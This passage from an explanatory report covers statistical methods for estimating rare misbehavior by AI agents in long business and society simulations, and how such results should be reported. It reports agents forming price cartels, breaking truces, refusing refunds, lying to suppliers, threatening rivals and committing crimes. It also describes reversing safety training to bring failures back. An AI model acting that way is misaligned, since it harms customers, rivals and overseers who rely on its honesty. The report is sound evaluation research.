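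A late start can therefore overstate misbehavior if the agent copies its predecessor, or understate it if the agent rejects the history. Neither study ran agents forward from both recorded and invented versions of the same events. An experimenter could do this by starting the agent from the same month-nine state with three different histories, one produced by the model itself, one by another model and one written by hand. If the agent behaves differently after the three histories, the two cheaper ones are not good substitutes for the model's own.

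### Predicting the outcome from the first week

The simplest way to save money is to stop runs early and predict the rest. Akkil and colleagues say that their five worlds diverged within the first week and that broad outcomes were essentially fixed by then. They suggest that predicting long-run outcomes from a short early period looks feasible. They did not test a forecast, but their published results allow a rough check.

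Only three of the five worlds can test whether the first week's crime predicts later crime, because all the agents in the Grok and GPT-5-mini worlds died within that week. Extending the first week's crime rate in a straight line would have worked for the Claude world, which had no crimes, and for the Gemini world, where crimes increased almost linearly. It would have failed for the mixed world, where crimes rose quickly and then leveled off. With two correct forecasts out of three, the 95% confidence interval for the method's accuracy is 9% to 99%.

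Even if all five forecasts were correct, the lower end of that interval would be only 48%. The researchers also chose the outcome labels, such as "Stability" and "Complexity", after seeing the complete runs, and it is unclear what would have counted as a wrong forecast of complexity.

Another problem is that the worlds ran on different models. If repeated runs of a configuration have consistent overall outcomes, as Akkil and colleagues report, anyone who knew the earlier runs could have predicted the outcome from the model's name before the first day. Early observation is useful only if it improves on that prediction, for instance by showing which of ten runs of the same configuration will go wrong. Emergence AI could test this by developing a forecasting rule on some of its repeated runs and applying it unchanged to the others.

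A one-week study would also have missed Kade's threat and thefts on day 10 in the mixed world, the result the company emphasizes most.

Vending-Bench shows similar late changes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory filled up after 51 days on average, at which point it began to lose its early messages, and its sales stopped after 102. An experiment that ended after 30 days would miss both changes. The average net worth of the o3-mini runs rose, leveled off and then fell.

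An early window may be more useful for deciding which runs to continue. Suppose 10 of 100 one-year runs would contain an event, and a warning sign in the first month, such as lying to a supplier, appears in 8 of those 10 and in 18 of the other 90. The experimenter could continue the 26 runs with the sign and a random 15 of the 74 without it. This would take 46 simulated years instead of 100. Each event among the 15 would count as about five (74 / 15) to make up for the runs that stopped. The estimated rate would be correct on average, but a single event among the 15 would raise it from 8% to 13%.

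The experimenter needs full-length runs to learn how reliable the sign is. If the sign appeared in 8 of 10 runs with an event, the 95% interval for the share of such runs in which it appears would be 44% to 97%. Finding those ten runs takes about 100 simulated years, which is worthwhile only if many later studies can use the same sign.

### What each design removes and adds

| Design | What it may remove | What it may add |
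|---|---|---|
| Jumping clock | Real waiting, changes in the outside world | Dates that conflict with live web pages |
| Coarser steps | Small decisions, chances to reconsider, schemes that unfold within a step | Higher stakes for each decision |
| More opportunities per day | Time to build up money and contacts, quiet periods | Scripted temptation, signs of a test |
| Late start | The agent's own path to that state, its self-written memory | Foreign style, formatting traces, a plan to copy |
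| Early window | A full memory, slow drift, rivals' dependence | An approaching end date, if the agent knows about it |

An experiment that combines several designs has the faults of each. A run that starts late, presents temptations daily and advances in monthly steps might be very cheap, but if it produced no events, there would be several possible reasons. Changing one thing at a time takes more runs but makes the result easier to interpret.

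Escobar and Meeker quote a reliability specialist, Evans, who considers acceleration factors of ten reasonable but says that much larger ones "tend to be figments of the imagination". His warning is sensible for designs that replace a year of decisions with a week of them. It need not apply to a clock that skips empty hours, since the agent makes the same decisions either way.

### Checking a compressed design against full runs

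The most direct check is to compare a few full-length runs with many compressed ones. If a compressed run costs a tenth as much as a full run of one simulated year, 60 compressed runs and five full ones cost as much as 11 simulated years, or about $1,100 to $8,900 at the fees Andon Labs published. Before starting, the experimenter writes down what would count as agreement between the two sets of runs.

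If 6 of the 60 compressed runs contain an event, the estimated rate is 10%. A reasonable criterion might be that no more than one of the five full runs contains an event. If the true full-length rate is also 10%, the design passes this check 92% of the time. But as the table shows, it will also often pass when the 10% estimate is badly wrong for full-length runs. The last column is for a study with 20 full runs, of which no more than four may contain an event.

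| True rate in full-length runs | Chance of passing with 5 full runs | Chance of passing with 20 full runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | more than 99% | more than 99% |
| 10% | 92% | 96% |
| 30% | 53% | 24% |
| 50% | 19% | 0.6% |

With five full runs, a compressed design that misses two-thirds of the misbehavior passes the check more than half the time. Neither version of the check detects a design that exaggerates the rate tenfold. Requiring at least one event in the 20 full runs would catch the exaggeration 82% of the time, but would also reject an accurate design 12% of the time. Escobar and Meeker similarly warn that accelerated-test data can usually reveal only the most serious errors in the assumed model.

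Measures of more common outcomes provide a better check. The experimenter can compare compressed and full runs on the agent's cash, the number of opportunities, the share of messages to suppliers that contain a false statement, and how often the agent mentions being in a test. Even for these measures, five full runs are few. With 60 compressed runs, the 95% margin of error on the difference in a normally distributed measure is about 0.9 standard deviations. Reducing it to 0.5 takes about 22 full runs. The criterion should therefore state the largest acceptable difference, not just require that the difference is not significant.

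When the compressed runs start late, the full runs can also help separate the effects of restoring a run from those of inventing its history. The experimenter can save each full run at month nine, restore it through the same software as the compressed runs and let it continue. If the restored businesses behave differently from the uninterrupted ones, the restoration itself is a likely cause. If they behave alike but the runs with invented histories differ, the invented history is probably the cause.

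Researchers also need to identify what caused each event. When a product fails in a stress test, engineers examine it to decide whether the same failure could happen in ordinary use. Researchers can likewise read the transcript and record what led the agent to act, such as surplus cash, a threat from a rival, a scripted offer or a plan it found in its history. If five of the six events in the compressed runs followed a scripted offer that never appears in a full run, only one event would count toward the ordinary rate, even though the original 10% might have passed the check.

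A design that fails the check can still be useful for finding examples. Engineers, for instance, test products under extreme conditions to expose weaknesses, without trying to predict how long the products will last. Such tests can also mislead. Escobar and Meeker mention a costly effort to eliminate a failure that would never have occurred in actual use. Before a developer retrains a model because of an event in a compressed run, it is worth checking whether the agent could reach the same situation in an ordinary run.

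## Estimating rates too low to observe directly

If an agent seized control of a market in one run out of a thousand, an experimenter would need about 3,000 ordinary runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Most statistical methods for such cases make the event more common in the experiment and then correct the estimate to account for this. Researchers have recently adapted several of these methods to language models but tested nearly all of them on short texts, so it is uncertain how well they would work for an agent that writes hundreds of thousands of tokens in a simulated year.

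*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes estimation (how often rare events happen) from exploration (what they look like). Finding an example is much easier than estimating a frequency. An experimenter who alters a model until it hoards gets a transcript of the altered model hoarding. To learn how often the original model hoards, the experimenter also has to calculate how much the alteration raised the probability of hoarding.

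### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the experimenter runs a version of the agent that is more prone to the behavior and gives each event a weight that corrects for the change. Let p(x) be the probability that the original agent produces transcript x, and q(x) the probability that the altered agent does. The weight is

w(x) = p(x) / q(x),

and the estimated per-run rate is the sum of the weights of all runs with an event, divided by the total number of runs. Suppose the altered agent hoards in 40 of 100 runs, and each of those 40 transcripts is 400 times less likely under the original agent. The estimate is then 40 × (1/400) / 100, or 0.1%. It is correct on average as long as the altered agent has some chance of producing every event that the original could produce.

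Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, created their altered models by adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activations. They calculated the vector by comparing average activations on harmful and harmless examples. Adding the vector at high strength produces text that the original model would almost never write, so they also mixed the original and altered models' token probabilities and let the original model take over partway through an answer. They then searched for the combination of settings that should give the most precise estimates.

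Angell and colleagues tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely token, but in 10,000 random attempts per request it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. Estimates from 1,000 weighted samples generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct ones. The researchers report that they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000. However, their comparison excluded requests for which the direct samples contained no harmful answer, where the method would be most useful.

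Importance sampling did less well in a later comparison. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts at one prompt. With 14,336 samples per estimate, the estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is less precise than the roughly 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ that direct sampling would have given. Liu and colleagues were presenting a rival method and may not have tuned this one as carefully, but the result shows that importance sampling does not always improve precision.

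A formula in Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, helps explain why. Relative to the square of the true rate, the variance of an estimate from n runs is

(1 / n) × [ (1 − r) / r + D / r ],

where r is the share of the altered model's runs that contain the event. D measures how unevenly the alteration raised the probabilities of different transcripts with an event. Raising r helps only if D stays small.

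As an example of a large D, suppose that the original agent hoards soda in 0.05% of runs and cash in another 0.05%, while the altered agent hoards soda in 50% of runs and cash in only 0.01%. Each soda run then has a weight of 0.001, and each cash run has a weight of 5. About 99% of studies with 100 altered runs will contain no cash hoarding and will estimate a rate of about 0.05%, half the true rate. The observed weights in these studies will all be similar, so nothing will look wrong. Most of the other studies will contain one cash run and estimate about 5%, which is about 50 times the true rate. Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights cannot prove that the altered model covers every form of the event.

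Iterative unalignment retrains the model to produce the event more often. The event is at first too rare to learn from, so the training uses a related signal that is available in every output. A penalty keeps the altered model close to the original and gets stronger when the weights become too uneven.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, using more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. They mostly used the appearance of a particular token in an output of at most 50 tokens, because they could calculate the true probability of such events independently. For token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting training. With GPT-2 and 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of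 about 16 of the true probability.

For an agent, the training signal could reward a step that the event requires. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes data, where the signal might reward only the delete command. In a vending simulation, the signal might reward asking a supplier for an exclusive contract. An agent that cornered its rival by another route would then be like the cash hoarder above.

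### Why the weights fail in long runs

The weight of a transcript is the product of the probability ratios for each token the agent writes. The probabilities of tool results and suppliers' replies cancel out because the environment responds the same way to both versions of the agent. Angell and colleagues give the corresponding formula for multi-turn conversations but tested only single answers from models that do not reason before answering.

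Small differences between the two versions multiply over a long text. If the logarithm of the ratio varies independently between tokens with a standard deviation of 0.1, the share of the sample that effectively counts after T tokens is about

e^(−0.01 × T).

This is 61% for 50 tokens but only 0.005% for 1,000. At 100,000 tokens, a modest amount for a simulated year, one run would have nearly all the weight no matter how many runs the experimenter bought.

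One remedy is to use the altered agent for only a small part of the run, such as a single 50-token message in a wholesale negotiation, and the original agent for the rest. Then only the altered agent's tokens affect the weight. But one message may not be enough to start a scheme that takes months.

Altering the environment instead may be more practical. Suppose the behavior is most likely when a rival is close to bankruptcy, which normally happens in 5% of simulation runs. The experimenter could make it happen in half of them. Each run with a near-bankrupt rival would then have a weight of 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, and each other run a weight of 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9. These weights don't depend on run length, and the method also works for hosted models whose token probabilities are unavailable.

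If 6 of the 30 runs with a struggling rival contained an event and none of the other 30 did, the estimated rate would be 6 × 0.1 / 60, or 1%. One event among the other 30 would raise the estimate to 4.2%. The method therefore works well only if the experimenter has correctly guessed what triggers the behavior.

### Reversing safety training

A developer that has trained a model to avoid a behavior has two versions of it, from before and after the training. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use the difference between them to make the behavior common again. For each token, they calculate

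log p_α = log p_before + α × (log p_before − log p_after) − c,

where c is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting α to −1 gives the model after safety training, and 0 gives the model before it. Higher values reverse the change further, until failures become frequent.

In their main example, they trained Qwen3-8B to compare secret codes in a way that does not leak information through timing. In 2,000 attempts, neither version typically fails at all. At α = 4.5, however, 124 of 1,024 attempts failed. The token probabilities in those 124 attempts also show how quickly the failure rate changes with α. The researchers can therefore project the rate back along a straight line:

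log P(α) = log P(4.5) + (α − 4.5) × slope.

This is a long projection. If the slope were 1.8, the failure rate after safety training would be about 0.0006%. A slope 10% smaller would make the estimate almost three times as high.

Of the 41 estimates from ALE, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured values. ALE estimated rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 using at most about 1,000 labeled attempts, plus a preliminary scan that needed no labels. Reichherzer and colleagues also tried importance sampling on the same attempts. Importance sampling was more accurate for short expressions, which could fail in only one way. For longer functions with several kinds of failure, it was sometimes far off, and the straight line was safer.

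Most outside evaluators lack the access that ALE requires, though developers have it. The method also assumes that reversing the training brings the behavior back. Training an agent to refuse dangerous requests may have had little effect on whether it hoards cash in a business, so reversing that training may not bring out hoarding. In a long run, altering every token could change what the agent does in the first week, and a failure rate measured months later would then come from a different kind of business.

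### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting leaves the agent unchanged. The experimenter saves a run when it reaches a milestone on the way to the event and starts several new branches from that point. If the event requires three milestones in order, its probability is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃,

where each factor is the chance of reaching the next milestone from the previous one.

For example, the agent might first have to build up surplus cash, then sign an exclusive contract with a rival's supplier, and finally use the contract to dictate the rival's prices. If it passes these milestones with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.25, the per-run rate is

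0.2 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.005,

or one run in 200. With 40 independent branches per stage, we can approximate the relative variance of the estimate by adding (1 − p) / (40 × p) for the three stages:

(4 + 9 + 3) / 40 = 0.4.

The relative standard error is the square root of this, or about 63%. For 120 full runs, it is √(0.995 / (0.005 × 120)), or 129%. If each stage takes a third of a run, the 120 branches also use as much compute as 40 full runs.

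| Design | Cost in full runs | Relative standard error | Chance of an estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 full runs | 40 | 223% | 82% |
| 120 full runs | 120 | 129% | 55% |
| 40 independent branches per stage | about 40 | 63% | 1.5% |
| 40 branches per stage, correlation 0.3 | about 40 | about 93% | about 9% |

An error of 63% is still large, giving a rough 95% interval of about 0.15% to 1.7%, but 120 full runs would more often than not contain no events.

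The last row of the table is more realistic, because branches from the same saved state share a history. About 8 of the first 40 runs would reach the first milestone, so the experimenter would start five branches from each. About four of those 40 branches would reach the second milestone, and each would then supply ten branches. With an intraclass correlation of 0.3 among branches from the same state, the design effects are 2.2 and 3.7, and the relative variance becomes

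0.1 + 0.225 × 2.2 + 0.075 × 3.7 = 0.87.

Even this may be optimistic, because the four states at the second milestone could all descend from a single first-stage run. Starting with more first-stage runs would help by supplying more independent histories. An experimenter can also repeat the whole procedure several times and calculate the error from the differences between the repetitions.

### When the agent takes another route

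In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimated how likely agents were to complete dangerous tasks by dividing the tasks into milestones. Agents started each milestone from a human-written solution to the previous ones. If an agent never passed a milestone, an expert chose among several of its proposed actions, and the researchers converted the amount of help into a probability. Each choice of the agent's top-ranked action halved the estimate, and each choice of its second-ranked action divided it by six. Ten trivial steps could therefore reduce the estimate by a factor of about 1,000, even if the agent would have completed all of them unaided.

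Other researchers soon tested the milestone method on ten tasks, with 100 attempts at each stage, mostly by GPT-4o. When they counted as successes only attempts that passed every milestone in the prescribed order, the estimates generally matched the success rates of complete runs. When they counted any attempt that reached the right final answer, the estimates were clearly too low, and for seven of the ten tasks the confidence interval did not contain the true rate. Agents had skipped milestones, passed them in a different order or found unanticipated solutions.

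The estimate also depended on the starting states. On one task, only seven of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, all with poor solutions, and continuing from these gave an estimate that was too low. Continuing from a human-written solution gave an estimate of 4.3%, when the true rate was 1%.

Acquisitive behavior that nobody asked for probably has even more routes than an assigned task. An agent could gain control over a rival by lending it money or taking over its location, without signing a supply contract. A milestone estimate that covers only the supply contract route would miss these cases, so it gives a lower limit for the behavior as a whole. It makes sense to read some full runs before choosing the milestones, and to define them by results, such as the share of a rival's stock that the agent controls, so that they cover several routes.

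### Splitting without fixed milestones

Liu and colleagues' method replaces milestones with a general measure of progress. They start many outputs at once and give each the same weight. At regular checkpoints, they pause the outputs, group them by how close each seems to the event, and assign the same number of continuations to every group. To do this, they copy outputs in small groups and drop some from large ones. The continuations in each group split its total weight equally. At the end, the estimated rate is the total weight of the outputs that contain the event.

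This estimate is correct on average however the researchers group the outputs, but its precision depends on the grouping. In the test with toxic stories, the best grouping used the model's internal activations for early text and a toxicity score for later text. It was as precise as direct sampling with 2.2 times as many stories. Using the toxicity score throughout was only as precise as direct sampling with 0.4 times as many stories, probably because the opening of a story rarely shows whether it will become toxic. Even with the best grouping, the estimate had a standard deviation of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, which is larger than the rate itself.

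The same problem could arise with AI agents. An agent with a large cash balance in March may be preparing to corner the market, or it may be running a good business. Grouping runs by cash could therefore waste branches on agents that will never do anything improper.

Splitting lets the experimenter reuse the runs if the definition of an event changes. When Liu and colleagues broadened their definition of a toxic story, most of their splitting estimates stayed within a few percent of the reference value. Estimates from importance sampling were about 60% too low under the broadest definition, because the altered model mostly produced the original kind of story.

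Other researchers have applied splitting to a model's inputs or its internal activations. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often random inputs make a model choose a particular next token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that Wu and Hilton's importance-sampling methods often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. Another of Wu and Hilton's methods avoided this by recombining parts of the model's internal activations, but it assumed that the parts were independent and tended to overestimate the probability of rare events.

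Parulekar and Liu instead apply splitting to the activations. At each level, they keep the activations closest to producing the token, make new variations of them and raise the threshold. They draw the variations from a fitted approximation of the model's activations, so errors in that approximation carry over to the estimate. In tests on models with one, two and four layers, their method usually did better than the recombination method when the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, but the recombination method could do better when underestimates were penalized much more. The tests covered only a single next token, so the closest use in an agent run would be to study one decision from a saved state.

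Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only the model's responses. They generate prompts from random numbers, score each response for severity, and keep the most severe share p₀. They then make small changes to the prompts behind those responses and repeat the process with a higher threshold. If they complete L levels before reaching the target severity, and k of the N responses at the last level meet it, the estimate is

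p₀^L × k / N.

For example, if p₀ = 0.1, two levels are completed and 30 of 100 responses are severe, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%.

Eshra and colleagues estimated the probability of extremely long answers and repetitive text in ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using as few as 200 evaluations. The probabilities apply to artificial prompts generated with the help of a separate model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues say the probabilities are not estimates of how common the behaviors are in real use.

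An experimenter could use the same approach to vary the starting conditions of a simulated business, such as supplier prices and rivals' cash. But 200 simulated years would cost about $21,000 to $162,000 at the fees Andon Labs published. Eshra and colleagues also took the model's most likely token every time, so the same prompt gave the same response. Because an agent's behavior varies between runs with the same starting conditions, the experimenter could mistake acquisitive behavior that occurred by chance for an effect of those conditions.

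Branching within a run also requires an environment that the experimenter can restore completely. This is possible if a program controls the bank balance, inventory and mailboxes and can save the counterparties' memories, but not once the agent has emailed a real supplier or opened an account on the live internet.

### Tail extrapolation

The methods above make the event happen, at least in an altered model or environment. Tail extrapolation instead uses the pattern of the most extreme results in a sample to predict events more extreme than any observed.

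Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used it to predict how dangerous the worst prompt in a large deployment would be. Each prompt has an elicitation probability p, the chance that the model responds to it with the behavior. They convert this into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and take the ten highest scores in a test set. They then fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, and extend it to rarer prompts.

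The value of −log p therefore shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1%. Then −log p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Another fall of a third gives 3.1, so we would expect the worst prompt in 10,000 to have a probability of about 4.6%, and the worst in 100,000 a probability of about 13%.

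The paper covers behaviors ranging from giving instructions for dangerous chemicals to taking power-seeking actions. In the tests on dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

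The average error, however, was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer who receives a single forecast cannot tell whether it is one of these. The method also assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request could change its probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a test set with only one kind of wording could be misleading.

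For most of their tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of a specific harmful output directly from the model's token probabilities, without sampling. This can't be done for a long run, so estimating the elicitation probability of one starting condition would take many runs, and the method needs estimates for at least 100 conditions. The method is more feasible for a single decision. An experimenter could save hundreds of points at which agents are about to reply to a rival and calculate the probability of a specific coercive message at each one, though this would miss coercive messages that are worded differently.

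It is also possible to extrapolate from a graded outcome that every run already produces. Suppose that in 10 of 100 runs, the agent at some point stores more than 60 days' worth of sales, and that those runs exceed the limit by 12 days on average. If the excess follows an exponential distribution, the chance that a run exceeds 120 days is

0.1 × e^(−60 / 12) = 0.0007,

or 0.07%. With only ten runs over the limit, the average excess has a standard error of about 32%. Changing it by one standard error in either direction gives estimates from 0.007% to 0.22%, which differ by a factor of more than 30.

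The projection also assumes that extreme cases have the same causes as moderate ones. Agents may store 70 days of stock because they forecast demand badly, and 200 days because they want to deprive a rival of supplies. The moderate cases would then provide no information about how often agents try to deprive a rival. A projection from 60 to 80 days is easier to justify than one from 60 to 200.

### Adaptive allocation

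If an agent misbehaves mainly in certain scenarios, the experimenter can run more of the trials there. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, choose scenarios with Thompson sampling, a method for choosing repeatedly between uncertain options. They keep a probability distribution over each scenario's failure rate. Before every trial, they draw a random value from each distribution, multiply it by a score for how serious a failure would be, and run the scenario with the highest result. They then update that scenario's distribution. Their full version also uses scenario features, such as whether a payment is involved, to predict failures before the first trial.

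The test used 824 recorded attempts by GPT-4o at 70 airline customer-service tasks. With a budget of 50 attempts, the method found 86% of the failures that a perfect choice of attempts could have found, with each failure weighted by its seriousness. Spreading the attempts evenly found 25%. But a much simpler rule, which usually picked the task with the highest product of seriousness and observed failure rate, found 82%. Most of the gain therefore came from a good estimate of which tasks mattered.

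The published totals also imply that more than a quarter of attempts in this test failed, so the method soon had failures to learn from. But if only one run in 200 contains an event, 50 runs will usually contain none, and the experimenter's prior guesses will determine almost the entire allocation. A more common act, such as lying to suppliers, could guide the search instead if it tends to occur in the same scenarios as the rare event.

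Maji and Ghose Chowdhury aim to find serious failures, not to estimate how often they happen. Treating the results as a random sample would greatly overstate the rate. In the earlier example with struggling rivals, suppose that the true rate is 20% in the 5% of markets that have one and 0.1% in the others. The overall rate is

0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.011,

or 1.1%. If the experimenter devotes 40 of 100 runs to markets with a struggling rival, about 8% of the runs will contain an event.

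The remedy is to estimate the rate separately for each kind of market and combine the results according to how common each kind is. The standard error is smallest when the number of runs in each group is proportional to

share of markets × √(rate × (1 − rate)).

For these rates, that means about 40 runs with a struggling rival and 60 without. These 100 runs give an estimate as precise as one from about 430 runs drawn at random. The experimenter does not know the rates in advance, but can use a pilot to help choose the split for the main study.

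It is better to keep that split fixed than to adjust it after every run. An adaptive method tends to stop sampling a scenario after a few clean runs, even if they were luck, so it never corrects the low estimate. It also provides no information about how common struggling rivals are in real markets. If their true share is 10% instead of 5%, the overall rate is almost twice as high, however precisely the experimenter has measured the rate in each group.

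### Checking an estimate that nobody can observe

Before relying on any of these methods for a rare act, an experimenter can test it on a common one. If about 10% of runs contain a false statement to a supplier, 100 ordinary runs are enough to measure that rate reasonably well, and a splitting or importance-sampling estimate should agree with it. Experimenters should not use a method that fails this check to study rarer behavior. A method that passes is more credible but could still fail on the rare act, which may need more milestones, larger changes to the model or a longer projection.

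Experimenters can also compare estimates from two methods that rely on different assumptions. Splitting can miss an unexpected route to the behavior, while altering the environment can miss an unexpected trigger. Close estimates, such as 0.4% and 0.6%, make both more believable. If the estimates are instead 0.01% and 2%, at least one of the assumptions is badly wrong, and the experimenter should report both figures rather than their average.

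An example from an altered agent can still be useful when no estimate of the act's rate is reliable. The experimenter can restore the state just before the act and run the original agent from there 50 times. If it commits the same act in five of those runs, its rate from that state is about 10%. The experimenter still doesn't know how often the original agent would reach that state by itself, but the developer can already start working to prevent the act.

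## Reporting rare events from a handful of runs

Readers who know how many runs contained an event, and how long each run lasted, can calculate their own interval and judge the experimenter's conclusion. If they have only a total and a striking transcript, they have to take the conclusion on trust. A complete report can fit on a page. It should contain:

- the condition, including the model version, reasoning effort, prompt, tools and memory policy
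- every run the experimenter started, including discarded ones, and why each ended
- the length of each run and the number of opportunities in it
- the number of events in each run and the day of the first one
- the confidence interval for the per-run rate, and the method behind it
- how people or programs searched the transcripts
- how many prompts or scenarios the experimenter tried first, and what happened in them
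- what the experimenter fixed in advance, and what changed later

Discarded runs matter because the reason a run was lost may be related to the behavior. For example, a provider's content filter might cut off an agent just as it starts to threaten a rival. If one of six completed runs contains an event and two more runs were discarded, the rate among completed runs is 17%, but the rate among all eight could be from 13% to 38%.

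Earlier trials can also change what a result means. Suppose an experimenter runs 20 prompts five times each and reports only the prompt with the most events. If the true rate is 1% under every prompt, the chance of at least one event in the 100 runs is 63%, and if one occurs, the published rate will be at least 20%. Readers who knew about the other 19 prompts would probably see one event in 100 runs.

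A dated file that other people can inspect is enough to show what experimenters fixed in advance. Plans rarely cover every case, so the report should also list any decisions they made after reading the transcripts.

A plus-or-minus figure needs a label, such as "standard deviation" or "standard error". Andon Labs' leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 at an average of $11,182 ± $2,094 across five runs. If $2,094 is the standard deviation between runs, the usual 95% interval for the average is about $8,600 to $13,800. If it is the standard error, the interval is about $5,400 to $17,000. The number of runs is also unclear, because a chart in a September 2026 Andon Labs post shows the same average but its caption gives six runs per model.

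### Eleven broken truces and $8.54 in refunds

In July 2026, Andon Labs tested Opus 5 in six games of the multi-agent Vending-Bench Arena. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that across the games, Opus 5 broke a total of 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, and paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds, compared with $655 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

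TechRepublic does not break down the 11 truces by run, and different breakdowns would support very different claims.

| Broken truces in each of the six runs | Runs with an event | Exact 95% interval for the per-run rate | What we could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 of 6 | 0.4% to 64% | Opus 5 can break truces, and once did so repeatedly |
| 5, 4, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 3 of 6 | 12% to 88% | It breaks truces in some games but not in others |
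| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 6 of 6 | 54% to 100% | It breaks truces in most games of this kind |

The comparison with GPT also depends on how the broken truces were spread across runs. If all 11 of Opus 5's came from one run and GPT's two came from separate runs, GPT would have broken truces in more runs than Opus 5.

We would also need to know how many truces each agent had agreed to. If Opus 5 had agreed to 40 truces and GPT to only two, Opus 5 would have broken about a quarter of its truces, and GPT would have broken both.

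It is also debatable whether a broken truce is acquisitive. TechRepublic describes the truces together with schemes to coordinate prices, so they were probably agreements not to undercut each other. Breaking such an agreement may lower prices for customers, and making it may be the more serious violation. A report should therefore count agreements and breaches separately.

The refund total is more informative. Refunds can't be negative, so Opus 5 paid almost nothing in each of the six games, at most $8.54. Whether it refused valid claims in every game depends on how many customers complained, and GPT-5.6 Sol may have paid $655 partly because it received more complaints. To find out, we would need the number of valid claims and the number paid in each run.

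Andon Labs does count price cartels by run. Opus 5 proposed or joined one in all six of its arena games, so the 95% interval for its per-run rate is 54% to 100%. Claude Opus 5.5 took part in none in its four games. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.005 for this difference, so even ten runs can give good evidence when the contrast is this sharp. But the two models faced different rivals, which may explain part of the difference.

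Andon Labs also reports that Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, which shows that the clean record was not due to a lack of opportunities. But four clean runs are still consistent with a per-run collusion rate of up to 53%.

Any report of the July games should also mention that, according to TechRepublic, every email to management received the same automatic reply and nobody intervened. An agent that learns nobody acts on complaints may behave differently from one with an attentive manager, so the results may not apply to a supervised business.

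### How a caveat gets lost

Akkil and colleagues put their disclaimer about ranking models from single runs in the limitations section of their paper on Emergence World. They add that they chose cheaper models, such as Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, over each company's flagship, which might behave differently.

Angelo (2026) covered the same experiment for Fortune in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*. The headline called Claude "the safest" and said that Grok had committed 180 crimes and gone extinct within four days. The article gives the full model names and the more exact figure of 183 crimes, but it does not mention the repeated runs or the disclaimer. It quotes the company's blog post and not the paper, so the reporter may never have seen the disclaimer.

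The headline ranks the models, which the researchers had declined to do. It also treats safety as a single quantity, although the Claude world had the most verified deceptions. Because it leaves out the model versions, readers could easily apply the result to every model sold as Claude or Grok.

The paper itself makes its disclaimer harder for reporters to preserve. In the limitations section, Akkil and colleagues ask readers not to treat the results as causal claims about the models. But in defining their measure of crime, they write that a high count under identical rules indicates a tendency "attributable to the model rather than to environmental conditions", so a reporter who read only the definition would have good reason to blame the model.

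People are more likely to repeat a caveat if it is part of the finding. For example, the researchers could write: "In a single 15-day run, ten agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed no crimes. In another single run, ten agents using Grok 4.1 Fast committed 183 in about four days." Someone shortening this could still leave out the number of runs, but they would have to do so deliberately.

Emergence AI may already have enough data for a stronger claim, because it ran each configuration several times. If four Claude worlds had no crimes and four Grok worlds all had some, Fisher's test would give a p-value of 0.03, compared with 0.10 for three worlds of each. The four-world result would support the claim that Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents are less likely than Grok agents to commit crimes in this simulation, but not that Claude is the safest model.

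Press accounts can also merge separate experiments. TechRepublic says Opus 5's record balance of $11,182 came from the competitive test, and adds that the model "got there" while lying to suppliers, breaking agreements with rivals and ignoring refund requests. But Andon Labs lists that balance under the single-player test, which has no rivals, so broken agreements can't have contributed to it. TechRepublic also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won the competitive games despite paying far more in refunds. Experimenters can make readers less likely to mix up the tests by giving each one its own table, with scores and misconduct side by side.

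### What a single case can prove

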